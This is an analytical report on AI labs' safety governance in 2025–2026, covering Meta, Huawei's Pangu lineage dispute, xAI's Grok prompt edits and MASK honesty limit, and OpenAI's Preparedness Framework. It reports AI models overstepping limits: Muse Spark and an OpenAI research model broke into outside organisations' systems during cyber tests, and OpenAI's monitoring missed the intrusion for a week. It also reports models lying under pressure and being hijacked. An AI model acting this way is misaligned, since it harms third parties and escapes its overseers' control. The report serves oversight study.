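Zuckerberg has since argued for openness again. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejected the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". The essay coincided with the announcement of an open version of Muse Spark, according to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), a Greek report from August.

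Open release lets outsiders study a model, and Zuckerberg argues that it also helps more people find and fix security flaws. But people who download a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, and Meta cannot monitor how they use it. Refusals and monitoring were the safeguards that lowered Muse Spark's rating from high. Meta's testers had not tried malicious retraining because they assumed that users would not have the weights. The April assessment therefore cannot justify an open release. Meta's own framework calls for an updated safety report when a model moves from closed to open.

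### A break-in during testing

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, the company running the test with Meta, had failed to block the model's internet access. Two days later Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg. In the letter, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), she asked whether the teams had followed Meta's approval and review procedures, and who could authorise running a model with fewer refusals. She wanted answers by 7 September.

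The disclosure shows that reviewing a model only when it is ready for release is too late for some dangers. Testers need to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, and someone should have to approve the test environment before they start. The disclosure does not establish that anyone skipped a review, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents.

### Muse Wonder and the plan for outside oversight

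In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for security flaws, but four months later it was letting them go. Stone blamed "clashing work styles" and said the lab remained focused on safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*, which cited Semafor.

Also in October, Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model so far, to developers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) attributes the safety standards to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently a new name for the policy or a successor to it. Meta promised a full safety report "soon", so developers could use the model before they could read the evidence for its release, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At launch, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse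 model has reached the AI frontier*).

According to InfoCom, Zuckerberg's August essay also included a plan for independent oversight of Meta's decisions to release models. This could fix the main weakness in the current process, provided the overseers can refuse a release and get test results directly from the testers rather than through Wang.

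## Huawei: rival Pangu teams and a dispute over a model's origin

Huawei makes phones, network equipment and AI chips, and since 2021 has also built a family of AI models called Pangu. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused the company of deriving one of them, Pangu Pro MoE, from a model made by its competitor Alibaba. Huawei denied the accusation. A second anonymous writer, who claimed to work at Huawei, then described two rival teams inside the company, one training models from scratch and the other relabelling models made elsewhere. No public evidence has settled either accusation.

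The dispute is about the model's lineage, meaning which earlier model, if any, its developers started from. Reviewers need to know this because a derived model can inherit its predecessor's flaws, and because some rules depend on it. For example, Microsoft's fine-tuning threshold is a fraction of the base model's training compute.

### Horse racing at Tencent

Several Chinese technology companies have let teams build rival products and then backed the winner. Tencent calls this "horse racing". Its most famous race began when Allen Zhang, who led a small team in Guangzhou, warned the chief executive, Pony Ma, that mobile messaging threatened QQ, the company's older chat service. According to the business school IMD, three teams then competed. The Shenzhen team adapted QQ for phones, the Chengdu team built an app around users' contacts, and Zhang's team built a new app that became WeChat. The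 race fitted Nelson's case for parallel work because a messaging app is cheap to prototype.

Tencent later tried to limit horse racing. The South China Morning Post reported that the practice had also made it harder for teams to share data, ideas and code. In 2018 Tencent's chief operating officer, Mark Ren, told colleagues that team leaders had to cooperate with each other.

Tencent has only partly consolidated its AI work. In January 2026 Ma told staff that the company would develop models and AI products together and lend employees between teams, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration*. He also praised Alibaba for building its Qwen assistant into all its services. By March, however, WeChat was exploring its own model to run agents inside the app, according to Cheng's *WeChat explores building in-house AI model as Tencent ramps up AI push*.

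### How HonestAGI compared the models

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. It has 72 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many smaller networks, called experts, of which only a few work on each token. Some experts tend to get much more work than others, which leaves chips idle. Huawei's paper *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) proposes grouping the experts to spread the work more evenly. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, so the model also advertised the chips.

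On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper disputing this. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying the weights of a finished model into a larger one, often a mixture of experts, and training it further.

Their measure uses the attention matrices, four large tables of numbers in each layer that help a model relate words to one another. It works as follows:

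1. Take one type of matrix and calculate the standard deviation of its numbers in each layer, which shows how widely they are spread.
2. Arrange the results from the first layer to the last to form a curve, and rescale it so that only its shape matters.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. A value of 1 means the shapes are identical.
4. Repeat this for the other three types of matrix and take the average.

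The four correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also tried the measure on models with a documented origin. One was a mixture of experts that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and its curves still resembled the smaller model's.

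### How much a correlation of 0.927 proves

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the measure reduces more than 14 billion numbers to 192. Two models could have similar curves because their developers chose similar designs and training methods. Yoon and colleagues themselves say the curves partly reflect a model's architecture.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) later applied the measure to unrelated models that had started from different random weights. The correlations were 0.913 and 0.916, almost as high as Huawei's. The correlation between a trained model and its own starting weights was only 0.149. Training apparently shapes the curve, so similar training may produce similar curves in unrelated models. But these models were tiny, and Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might not work below a billion parameters.

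The measure did much better on a benchmark of larger public models, where it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025, *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*). With a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 99.2% of the related ones. Even so, a company comparing a new model with 50 unrelated ones at this threshold would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match, if the errors were independent.

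The HonestAGI result was a good reason to investigate Pangu Pro MoE but a poor basis for the paper's accusations of fabrication and misconduct, since a correlation cannot show what Huawei's staff knew or intended.

Zhang and Goldstein offer a stronger test, which compares the two models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) for the tokens they share. It finds the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's. This rotation should look random for unrelated models, but for related ones it should leave most coordinates in place or only reorder them.

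Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen use different tokenizers, so they split text into tokens differently, and a test for shared origin has to work across tokenizers. Zhang and Goldstein tried theirs on a small Qwen model after replacing its embeddings with new ones trained with another tokenizer. After about 3.3 billion tokens of training, the test clearly linked the modified model to the original. In February 2026 they still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models of "unclear origin".

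### Huawei's denial

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, replied on 5 July that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that its developers had followed the licences of any open-source code they used. The lab did not say which models they had drawn on, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* noted.

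HonestAGI had also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025) reported Huawei's reply that using open-source code was standard practice and that the company clearly marked such code. This is a reasonable answer about the code, but a model's trained weights are separate, and developers often reuse one without the other.

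Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets other companies modify and sell it if they keep the required notices. Huawei could therefore have lawfully built on Qwen by giving credit. If the accusation is true, Huawei's more serious wrong was telling customers, and perhaps its own executives, that it had trained the model from scratch.

### The second anonymous text

A long Chinese text titled *盘古之殇* (2025), roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu", was circulating by 6 July. The writer claimed to be on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab and admitted that part of the story came from colleagues. They provided no internal records, saying they feared Huawei would identify them. The allegations about the models remain unverified.

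The writer describes a main language-model team, which had a weak model with 135 billion parameters, and a rival lab that specialised in small models. The rival lab produced a replacement, supposedly by improving the old model, and scores rose by about ten points after fairly little training. Colleagues allegedly discovered that the replacement came from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B. It had 82 layers, compared with 107 in the old model, and the code still contained Qwen's name. Huawei supposedly supplied this model to outside customers.

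According to the writer, the main team then trained a new model of the same size from scratch, and Huawei released it as Pangu Ultra. The rival lab allegedly made Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B and kept training it to hide its origin, using enough computing power to have trained a comparable model honestly. Later, while the main team was training a model with 718 billion parameters from scratch, the lab allegedly relabelled a version of DeepSeek-V3, a model from another Chinese company. The writer says that managers would have cancelled the main team's project if its leader had not insisted on continuing.

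Details about offices and Saturday shifts make it plausible that the writer worked at Huawei, but they do not prove anything about the models. The writer also had a grudge, and accused the rival lab of taking the main team's data and code. Still, Huawei could check some of the claims in an afternoon, since anyone with access to the old files could count the layers or look for Qwen's name.

The writer alleges that Huawei already had procedures for tracking model versions and lineage, and complains that they slowed the main team while the rival lab never seemed to follow them. If this is true, either the lab bypassed rules that applied to it, or managers had exempted it and left a gap in the review process. The writer also reports, as hearsay, that some staff wanted to complain to the office that handles breaches of Huawei's business conduct rules, but their leaders stopped them.

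Interest in the dispute revived in March 2026, when the director of Noah's Ark Lab left Huawei, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy*. He had reportedly founded a start-up that builds AI agents, and the report gives no evidence that he left because of the allegations.

### Who should check, and with what records

When teams compete, the people who know a model's origin have little reason to disclose it. The winning team does not want to admit that it had a head start. The losing team has a motive to expose it, but managers can easily dismiss the complaint as resentment, and they may be pleased with the winner's scores.

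Suppose one team trains a model from scratch for six months and scores 70 on an internal test, while another starts from a public model without saying so and scores 80 after one month. An executive who sees only the scores will give the second team more computing power, and the first team will learn to copy its approach. The company therefore has to check what each model was built from before it compares scores. The group that runs the company's chips is well placed to enforce this, because it could refuse to start a large training run until the team has registered its starting weights with a central reviewer. Teams could still start from a public model, which is often sensible, as long as they declared it.

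*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the records needed, a "training transcript" made up of the training settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The first checkpoint would be the most useful in Huawei's case. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a statistical test of whether that checkpoint's weights are random, as they should be if the developers started from scratch. A checker can then repeat a few stretches of training with the listed data and see whether each result matches the next checkpoint.

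The training log would also help show whether the model was built on Qwen. A model with random weights can only guess the next token, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens its average error, or loss, should start near ln 150,000, or 11.9. A model built on Qwen would normally start much lower. If its developers had changed the tokenizer, its loss might also start high, but it should then fall unusually fast. A bill for computing power would be much weaker evidence, because the anonymous writer alleges that the rival lab used enough to train a model from scratch anyway. A list of training data would not be enough on its own either, since an upcycled model and a new one could learn from the same text.

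Teams can forge records, and researchers have fooled an early version of this kind of check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) offers defences against the published attacks but states that they are not provably robust. It would help if the computing cluster automatically saved checkpoints where the team could not edit them. A trusted outside auditor could then examine them without the company having to publish its data or methods.

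Outsiders can also use published weights alone to test whether two models were trained independently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that shuffles one model's internal units to create many equivalent copies. If the original is much more similar to a second model than the copies are, the two models were probably not trained independently. This version requires both models to have the same architecture, but another can compare models with different architectures.

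### What Chinese rules ask of companies

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are relevant to disputes over a model's origin because they require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. Regulators can ask providers where their training data came from. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

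The February 2024 technical standard for these assessments focuses on a model's outputs. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The standard's only requirement on lineage is that a company building its service on another company's model must use one that has already been through filing. But the regulator depends on the company to declare this, and a team that had deceived its own executives would presumably mislead the company's filing staff too.

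Even an honest declaration might have changed little, since Alibaba's Qwen service had completed filing in 2023. The Interim Measures also exclude research and internal use that is not offered to the public as a service. Huawei sells Pangu mainly to government bodies, banks and manufacturers, so some uses may fall outside the filing rules.

Under trial measures in force since December 2023, a company doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including experts in ethics and law and at least one person from outside the company. Researchers apply to the committee before they begin, and projects that could sway public opinion also need a second review by outside experts.

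This gives the company a committee that could ask a team whether it plans to train a model from scratch or start from existing weights. But the measures mainly address harm to people, misuse of data and unfair treatment, and they do not require the committee to inspect checkpoints or verify a model's stated origin. A team could get approval to train from scratch and then load someone else's weights, and the committee would find out only if it checked the training run.

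## xAI: changes to Grok outside review, and safety without a separate department

The best-documented failures at xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, happened when staff changed Grok, a chatbot that people were already using. Grok has its own app and also replies publicly to users of X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed two of Grok's worst episodes in 2025 on employees who had edited the chatbot's instructions without approval.

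These instructions form the system prompt, a text that the company places before every conversation. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the new version can reach every user at once. The prompt is also one of xAI's safeguards. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model, which is for programmers, refused far more harmful requests when the prompt included the company's safety policy. That result depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a later edit to the prompt can undo it.

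### Two unauthorised edits

In February 2025 users found a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to Fortune (2025), he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said Musk wasn't involved.

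xAI removed the line after users complained. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported the complaints and Babuschkin's confirmation on the same day, 23 February. It is unclear how long the line had been there before anyone noticed.

Babuschkin blamed the mistake on a newcomer's habits, but a longtime employee could presumably have made the same edit, since nothing stopped one person from changing Grok for everybody. He did not mention a rule requiring approval. If xAI had such a rule, the edit was a review bypass; otherwise it was a coverage gap.

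The May episode is easier to classify as a bypass, because xAI said its existing code review for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced the company's explanation that someone had altered the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person got such extensive access or why the change initially went unnoticed.

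xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would work round the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Only the extra checks would stop a bad edit before it reached users. The most reliable check would be a system that blocks unapproved prompts from being deployed, but xAI did not say whether it had built one. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders find a bad line, but they have to trust that Grok is running the published version.

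Users noticed both edits before xAI announced anything. The company later presented public scrutiny as a strength, writing in its risk framework that Grok's presence on X helped it find and respond to risks quickly. This scrutiny probably does help, but it also means the public may be the first to test a change.

### Grok 4 looks up its own name

The problems in July 2025 had a different cause. On 15 July, xAI explained two odd habits of its newly released model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet because it didn't have one, and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align its answer with the company's. The statement did not explain the offensive posts of 8 July.

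xAI again corrected the behaviour by editing the prompt, this time publishing the change. Among other things, it told Grok to base its answers on its own independent analysis.

Nothing in this explanation suggests that anyone evaded review. The behaviour came from combining a new model with live search, and a tester could have found it by asking simple personal questions. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so it is unclear what testing the company did.

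xAI's published rules did not require one. In February, xAI (2025) had issued a draft risk framework for "future models not currently in development". The company later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024, so the draft excluded its next flagship model. This was a coverage gap. xAI published a fuller framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, when the model was already in public use.

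### The limit on lying

The August framework contained a numerical limit on dishonesty, measured by a test called MASK. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question neutrally, to find out what it believes.
2. Ask again in a scenario that puts pressure on it to lie.
3. Count a lie if the second answer contradicts the belief.

In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can lie in fewer than 50% of cases without being honest in most of them. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

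xAI (2025) wrote that its criterion for "system deployment" was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Six days later, it reported in the model card for Grok Code Fast 1 that this model had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and the company did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

The coding model's card does not mention the threshold. In it, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running nearly all the tests it had run on Grok 4. Some accounts, however, say that xAI considered the model exempt. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, summarised the company's justification as a claim that the threshold didn't apply.

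The watchdog AI Lab Watch pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework has no exemption for coding models either. The Information then reported that xAI had broken its own policy.

xAI did have a possible defence. Under another clause in the framework, the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks shown by one benchmark. The example given was a model with hacking skills that the company would release to trusted parties for defensive work. But xAI did not cite this clause for Grok Code Fast 1 or describe any benefits that would justify an exception, and it offered the model to businesses and through outside partners.

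This is best classed as a bypass rather than a coverage gap, because the rule covered the model but there is no sign that anyone applied the limit before release. It was an unusual bypass in that staff ran the required test and published the score. If an executive knowingly accepted the score in private, the case was closer to overruling.

The breach may not have made the model much more dangerous. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when instructed to, which is a poor guide to whether it would pursue goals of its own. xAI also found that the coding model had less knowledge of weapons and hacking than Grok 4. But a coding agent can edit files and run programs, so being built for coding is a weak reason to worry less about its honesty. In xAI's tests, the model complied with 17% of harmful agentic requests, and attackers hijacked it in 26.9% of attempts.

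xAI could have changed the rule if it thought MASK was unsuitable for coding models, but it kept the same limit in a revised framework that December (xAI, 2025). Gallagher reports a score of 49% for another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. She calls this an honesty rate, but she must mean dishonesty, since she also places it just below the threshold. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three points either way, so a score of 49% would be hard to distinguish from a fail.

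### "Everyone's job is safety"

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Within days, Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced that he was leaving. With his departure, half of xAI's 12 founders had left, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

Two former xAI employees described the company's safety work anonymously to The Verge (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI". He said the company had let its safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. By his account, staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. Musk's new organisation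 chart showed no safety team. Its four areas were the main Grok model and voice; coding; images and video; and a project to imitate whole companies in software.

These allegations come from people who had left the company, and may be exaggerated. The *Washington Post* had reported slightly earlier that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin also found that xAI was advertising new safety jobs (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*).

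Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety" and did not claim that xAI had a safety department. He dismissed having one as a "fake department with no power" that existed to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX made the safest car and the safest rocket without safety teams. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi reproduced the exchange and objected that both companies do have safety teams. SpaceX has one for flight safety and another for mission assurance. Tesla's environmental, health and safety team is a weaker counterexample because such teams mainly protect workers. Musk also cited NASA's trust in SpaceX's Dragon capsule, but NASA is an outside customer that can refuse to fly its astronauts.

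His argument is better than his examples. The people who build a model know it best and can fix a problem while that is still easy. If a company has a separate safety department, the builders may stop looking for problems, thinking that is somebody else's job. A department that cannot stop a launch may also do harm by making the company look more careful than it is. Google's reviewers recommended blocking Bard, and Google launched it anyway. On this view, whoever builds a feature should answer for its safety and have the authority to delay it. This goes further than embedded review, because the builders would not have specialists working alongside them.

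Neither prompt edit refutes Musk, because both show that builders need to check one another, which they can do without a safety department. The employee in February apparently felt responsible for Grok and made it worse while trying to help. A second engineer could have caught the mistake. In May, someone bypassed an existing review process, and a technical lock would have helped more than another department.

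The MASK result is harder to reconcile with his argument. xAI tested its own model, got a bad score and gave reasons for discounting it. A reviewer responsible for enforcing the framework would at least have asked which clause permitted the release.

The *Post*'s sources said that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned management that xAI's image tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that they had difficulty working out which xAI team to contact. In early December 2025, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving. That month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and users made huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. Musk said he was not aware of Grok producing any naked images of minors. Because xAI had made everyone responsible for safety, X's safety staff had no particular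 person to call. Giving one named person authority over the image tools would have helped, even without a separate safety department.

Musk's approach also relies on engineers being able to object. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says the firing came shortly before he was due to present his concerns to xAI's leaders. A month before his dismissal, xAI had promised in its framework that employees could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation.

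### After the merger with SpaceX

In March 2026 Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only two co-founders were left besides him. Grok's developers have also changed, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* credits that model jointly to SpaceXAI and Cursor, a company that makes coding software.

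xAI also changed how it measures honesty. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, staff used a modified version of MASK, although the limit in force referred to the original. They also described penalising harmful behaviour during training, with a language model judging how serious it was. This fits Musk's idea of making safety part of the building work, though it does not provide an independent check.

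xAI (2026) replaced the framework on 30 June and dropped the MASK limit.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published limit on lying | Below 50% on MASK | Below 50% on MASK | None |
| Who checks compliance | xAI, with no reviewer named | "Risk owners", who also manage the risks | Legal and compliance reviewers, not named |
| Use inside the company | Not mentioned | Review before extensive use | Risks must be acceptable before use |
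| Reassessment after release | No schedule | No schedule | At least yearly, with smaller checks possible in between |

The new framework is stricter in some ways. xAI now promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and says it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable. It may also run smaller evaluations after a model update, a serious incident or a change in use that materially increases risk. But outsiders will find it harder to catch a breach, because they no longer have a published honesty score to compare with a limit.

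The framework's list of possible triggers for evaluation does not include edits to the system prompt. xAI might treat a major edit as an updated model, but an edit like the one in May 2025 could easily go unevaluated until it caused an incident. Separate code review may cover such changes, though the framework does not describe it. The short governance section does not name a safety team or an officer who can refuse a release.

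The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F in July, down from a D. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the new framework, and xAI did not answer its survey.

Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, former OpenAI employees wrote a letter calling for more disclosure to investors. WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn* reported that they wanted SpaceX to say whether xAI would keep building frontier models, since SpaceX had agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. They argued that if xAI did keep building them, it should have to publish a safety and governance plan. SpaceX has since signed White House commitments that include forming an internal safety team,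 the kind of body Musk had dismissed in February.

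## OpenAI: release review and models used only inside the company

Unlike xAI, OpenAI has a standing group of safety reviewers and a written process that leads from test results to a decision by the chief executive. It designed that process mainly to decide which models to release, but its most serious known failure of 2026 involved a model it had not released. It has since added checks before staff use a model and before its training finishes.

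### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules and covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff track model abilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each area has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

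A model normally goes through these steps before release:

1. Staff run automated tests that indicate whether the model may have reached a threshold, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts.
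3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

The first version of the framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, assigned the testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. That team also forecast risks and combined its findings in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version refers only to "our team".

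The Safety Advisory Group can only advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A chief executive could therefore release a model against the group's advice without breaking the rules.

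The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But releases do not need the committee's advance approval, so the directors can stop one only if they hear about it in time. OpenAI's earlier directors complained that they had not heard what the joint board with Microsoft had approved. The current rules help a little, because any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

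OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

### What the framework required inside the company

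The 2023 version defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". The 2025 version also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on existing ones. It lists fewer protections for these internal agents.

| Rating | Before release | For internal use | During development |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse | None listed | Security controls |
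| High, cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against harmful acts by the model itself, if use is large-scale | Security controls |
| High, self-improvement | General duty to reduce severe risks | None listed | Security controls |
| Critical, any ability | General duty to reduce severe risks | Same as during development | Halt until OpenAI has set strong enough standards, then apply them throughout |

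In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies what safety testing they required before broad internal deployment. OpenAI replied that models at the Critical level, or heading for it, would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it released the models, and that it had no such models. Asked about particular measures, such as logging how staff used a model or checking the model's activity for anything abnormal, OpenAI referred to the same answer. One other company said it had no formal requirements for internal use, and another said it put the same effort into managing risks from internal and external use.

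OpenAI had partly foreseen what could go wrong below the Critical level. In its framework, it warns that a model with High hacking skills that could also work alone for long periods might get around the company's isolated test environments and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The cybersecurity row therefore has an entry for internal use, but it applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and a research team testing an experimental model could reasonably think it was not deploying anything.

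OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written in May 2026 to meet new legal duties. It covers models the company has released, and applies to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might escape oversight. In it, OpenAI also describes its models as running in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an internal research model was mainly responsible for compromising the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

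*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, helps explain the delay. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous: staff use of models for work, and its most advanced reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for finished tasks. It did not monitor all of the other runs in which a model could use tools.

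By OpenAI's account, its monitoring had a coverage gap. The company has not said that anyone skipped a required review. It later tested the safeguards used in its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident, which would mean that customers were using a better-protected system than its researchers were.

In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the incident was one of 80 involving a "loss of control" and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

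Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

### What happened to the preparedness team

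OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff at the same time. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 11 July 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke. On 17 August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July.

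OpenAI denied this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two sides have a narrow disagreement, over whether a team still exists when its members work in different groups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the *Financial Times* had also described senior staff in existing teams taking over separate subjects, and that this is not in dispute. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos*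 (2026).

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that OpenAI called the change "streamlining". There is a good case for it. A virologist can do more to protect a model from misuse by working every day with the people building its biology safeguards than by working in a separate team. The risks in the framework require very different kinds of expertise, and reports could easily end up waiting for a small central team to review them.

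Critics object that no single team now has a view of every danger, which matters because the dangers interact. A model that is good at hacking may be able to tamper with the tests for biological risk, and the cybersecurity specialist and the biologist could each miss this while doing their own jobs well. The Safety Advisory Group still considers all the risks together, but it depends on staff reports that the old team was responsible for combining. Jain could combine them instead, but that would be a lot to expect of one executive who also manages the specialists, particularly if she is under pressure to keep research on schedule.

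The Hugging Face incident happened before the reorganisation, so the reorganisation cannot have caused it. Safety staff also seem to have kept some power after the reorganisation, judging by what OpenAI did with one of its models that September.

### The first Critical model

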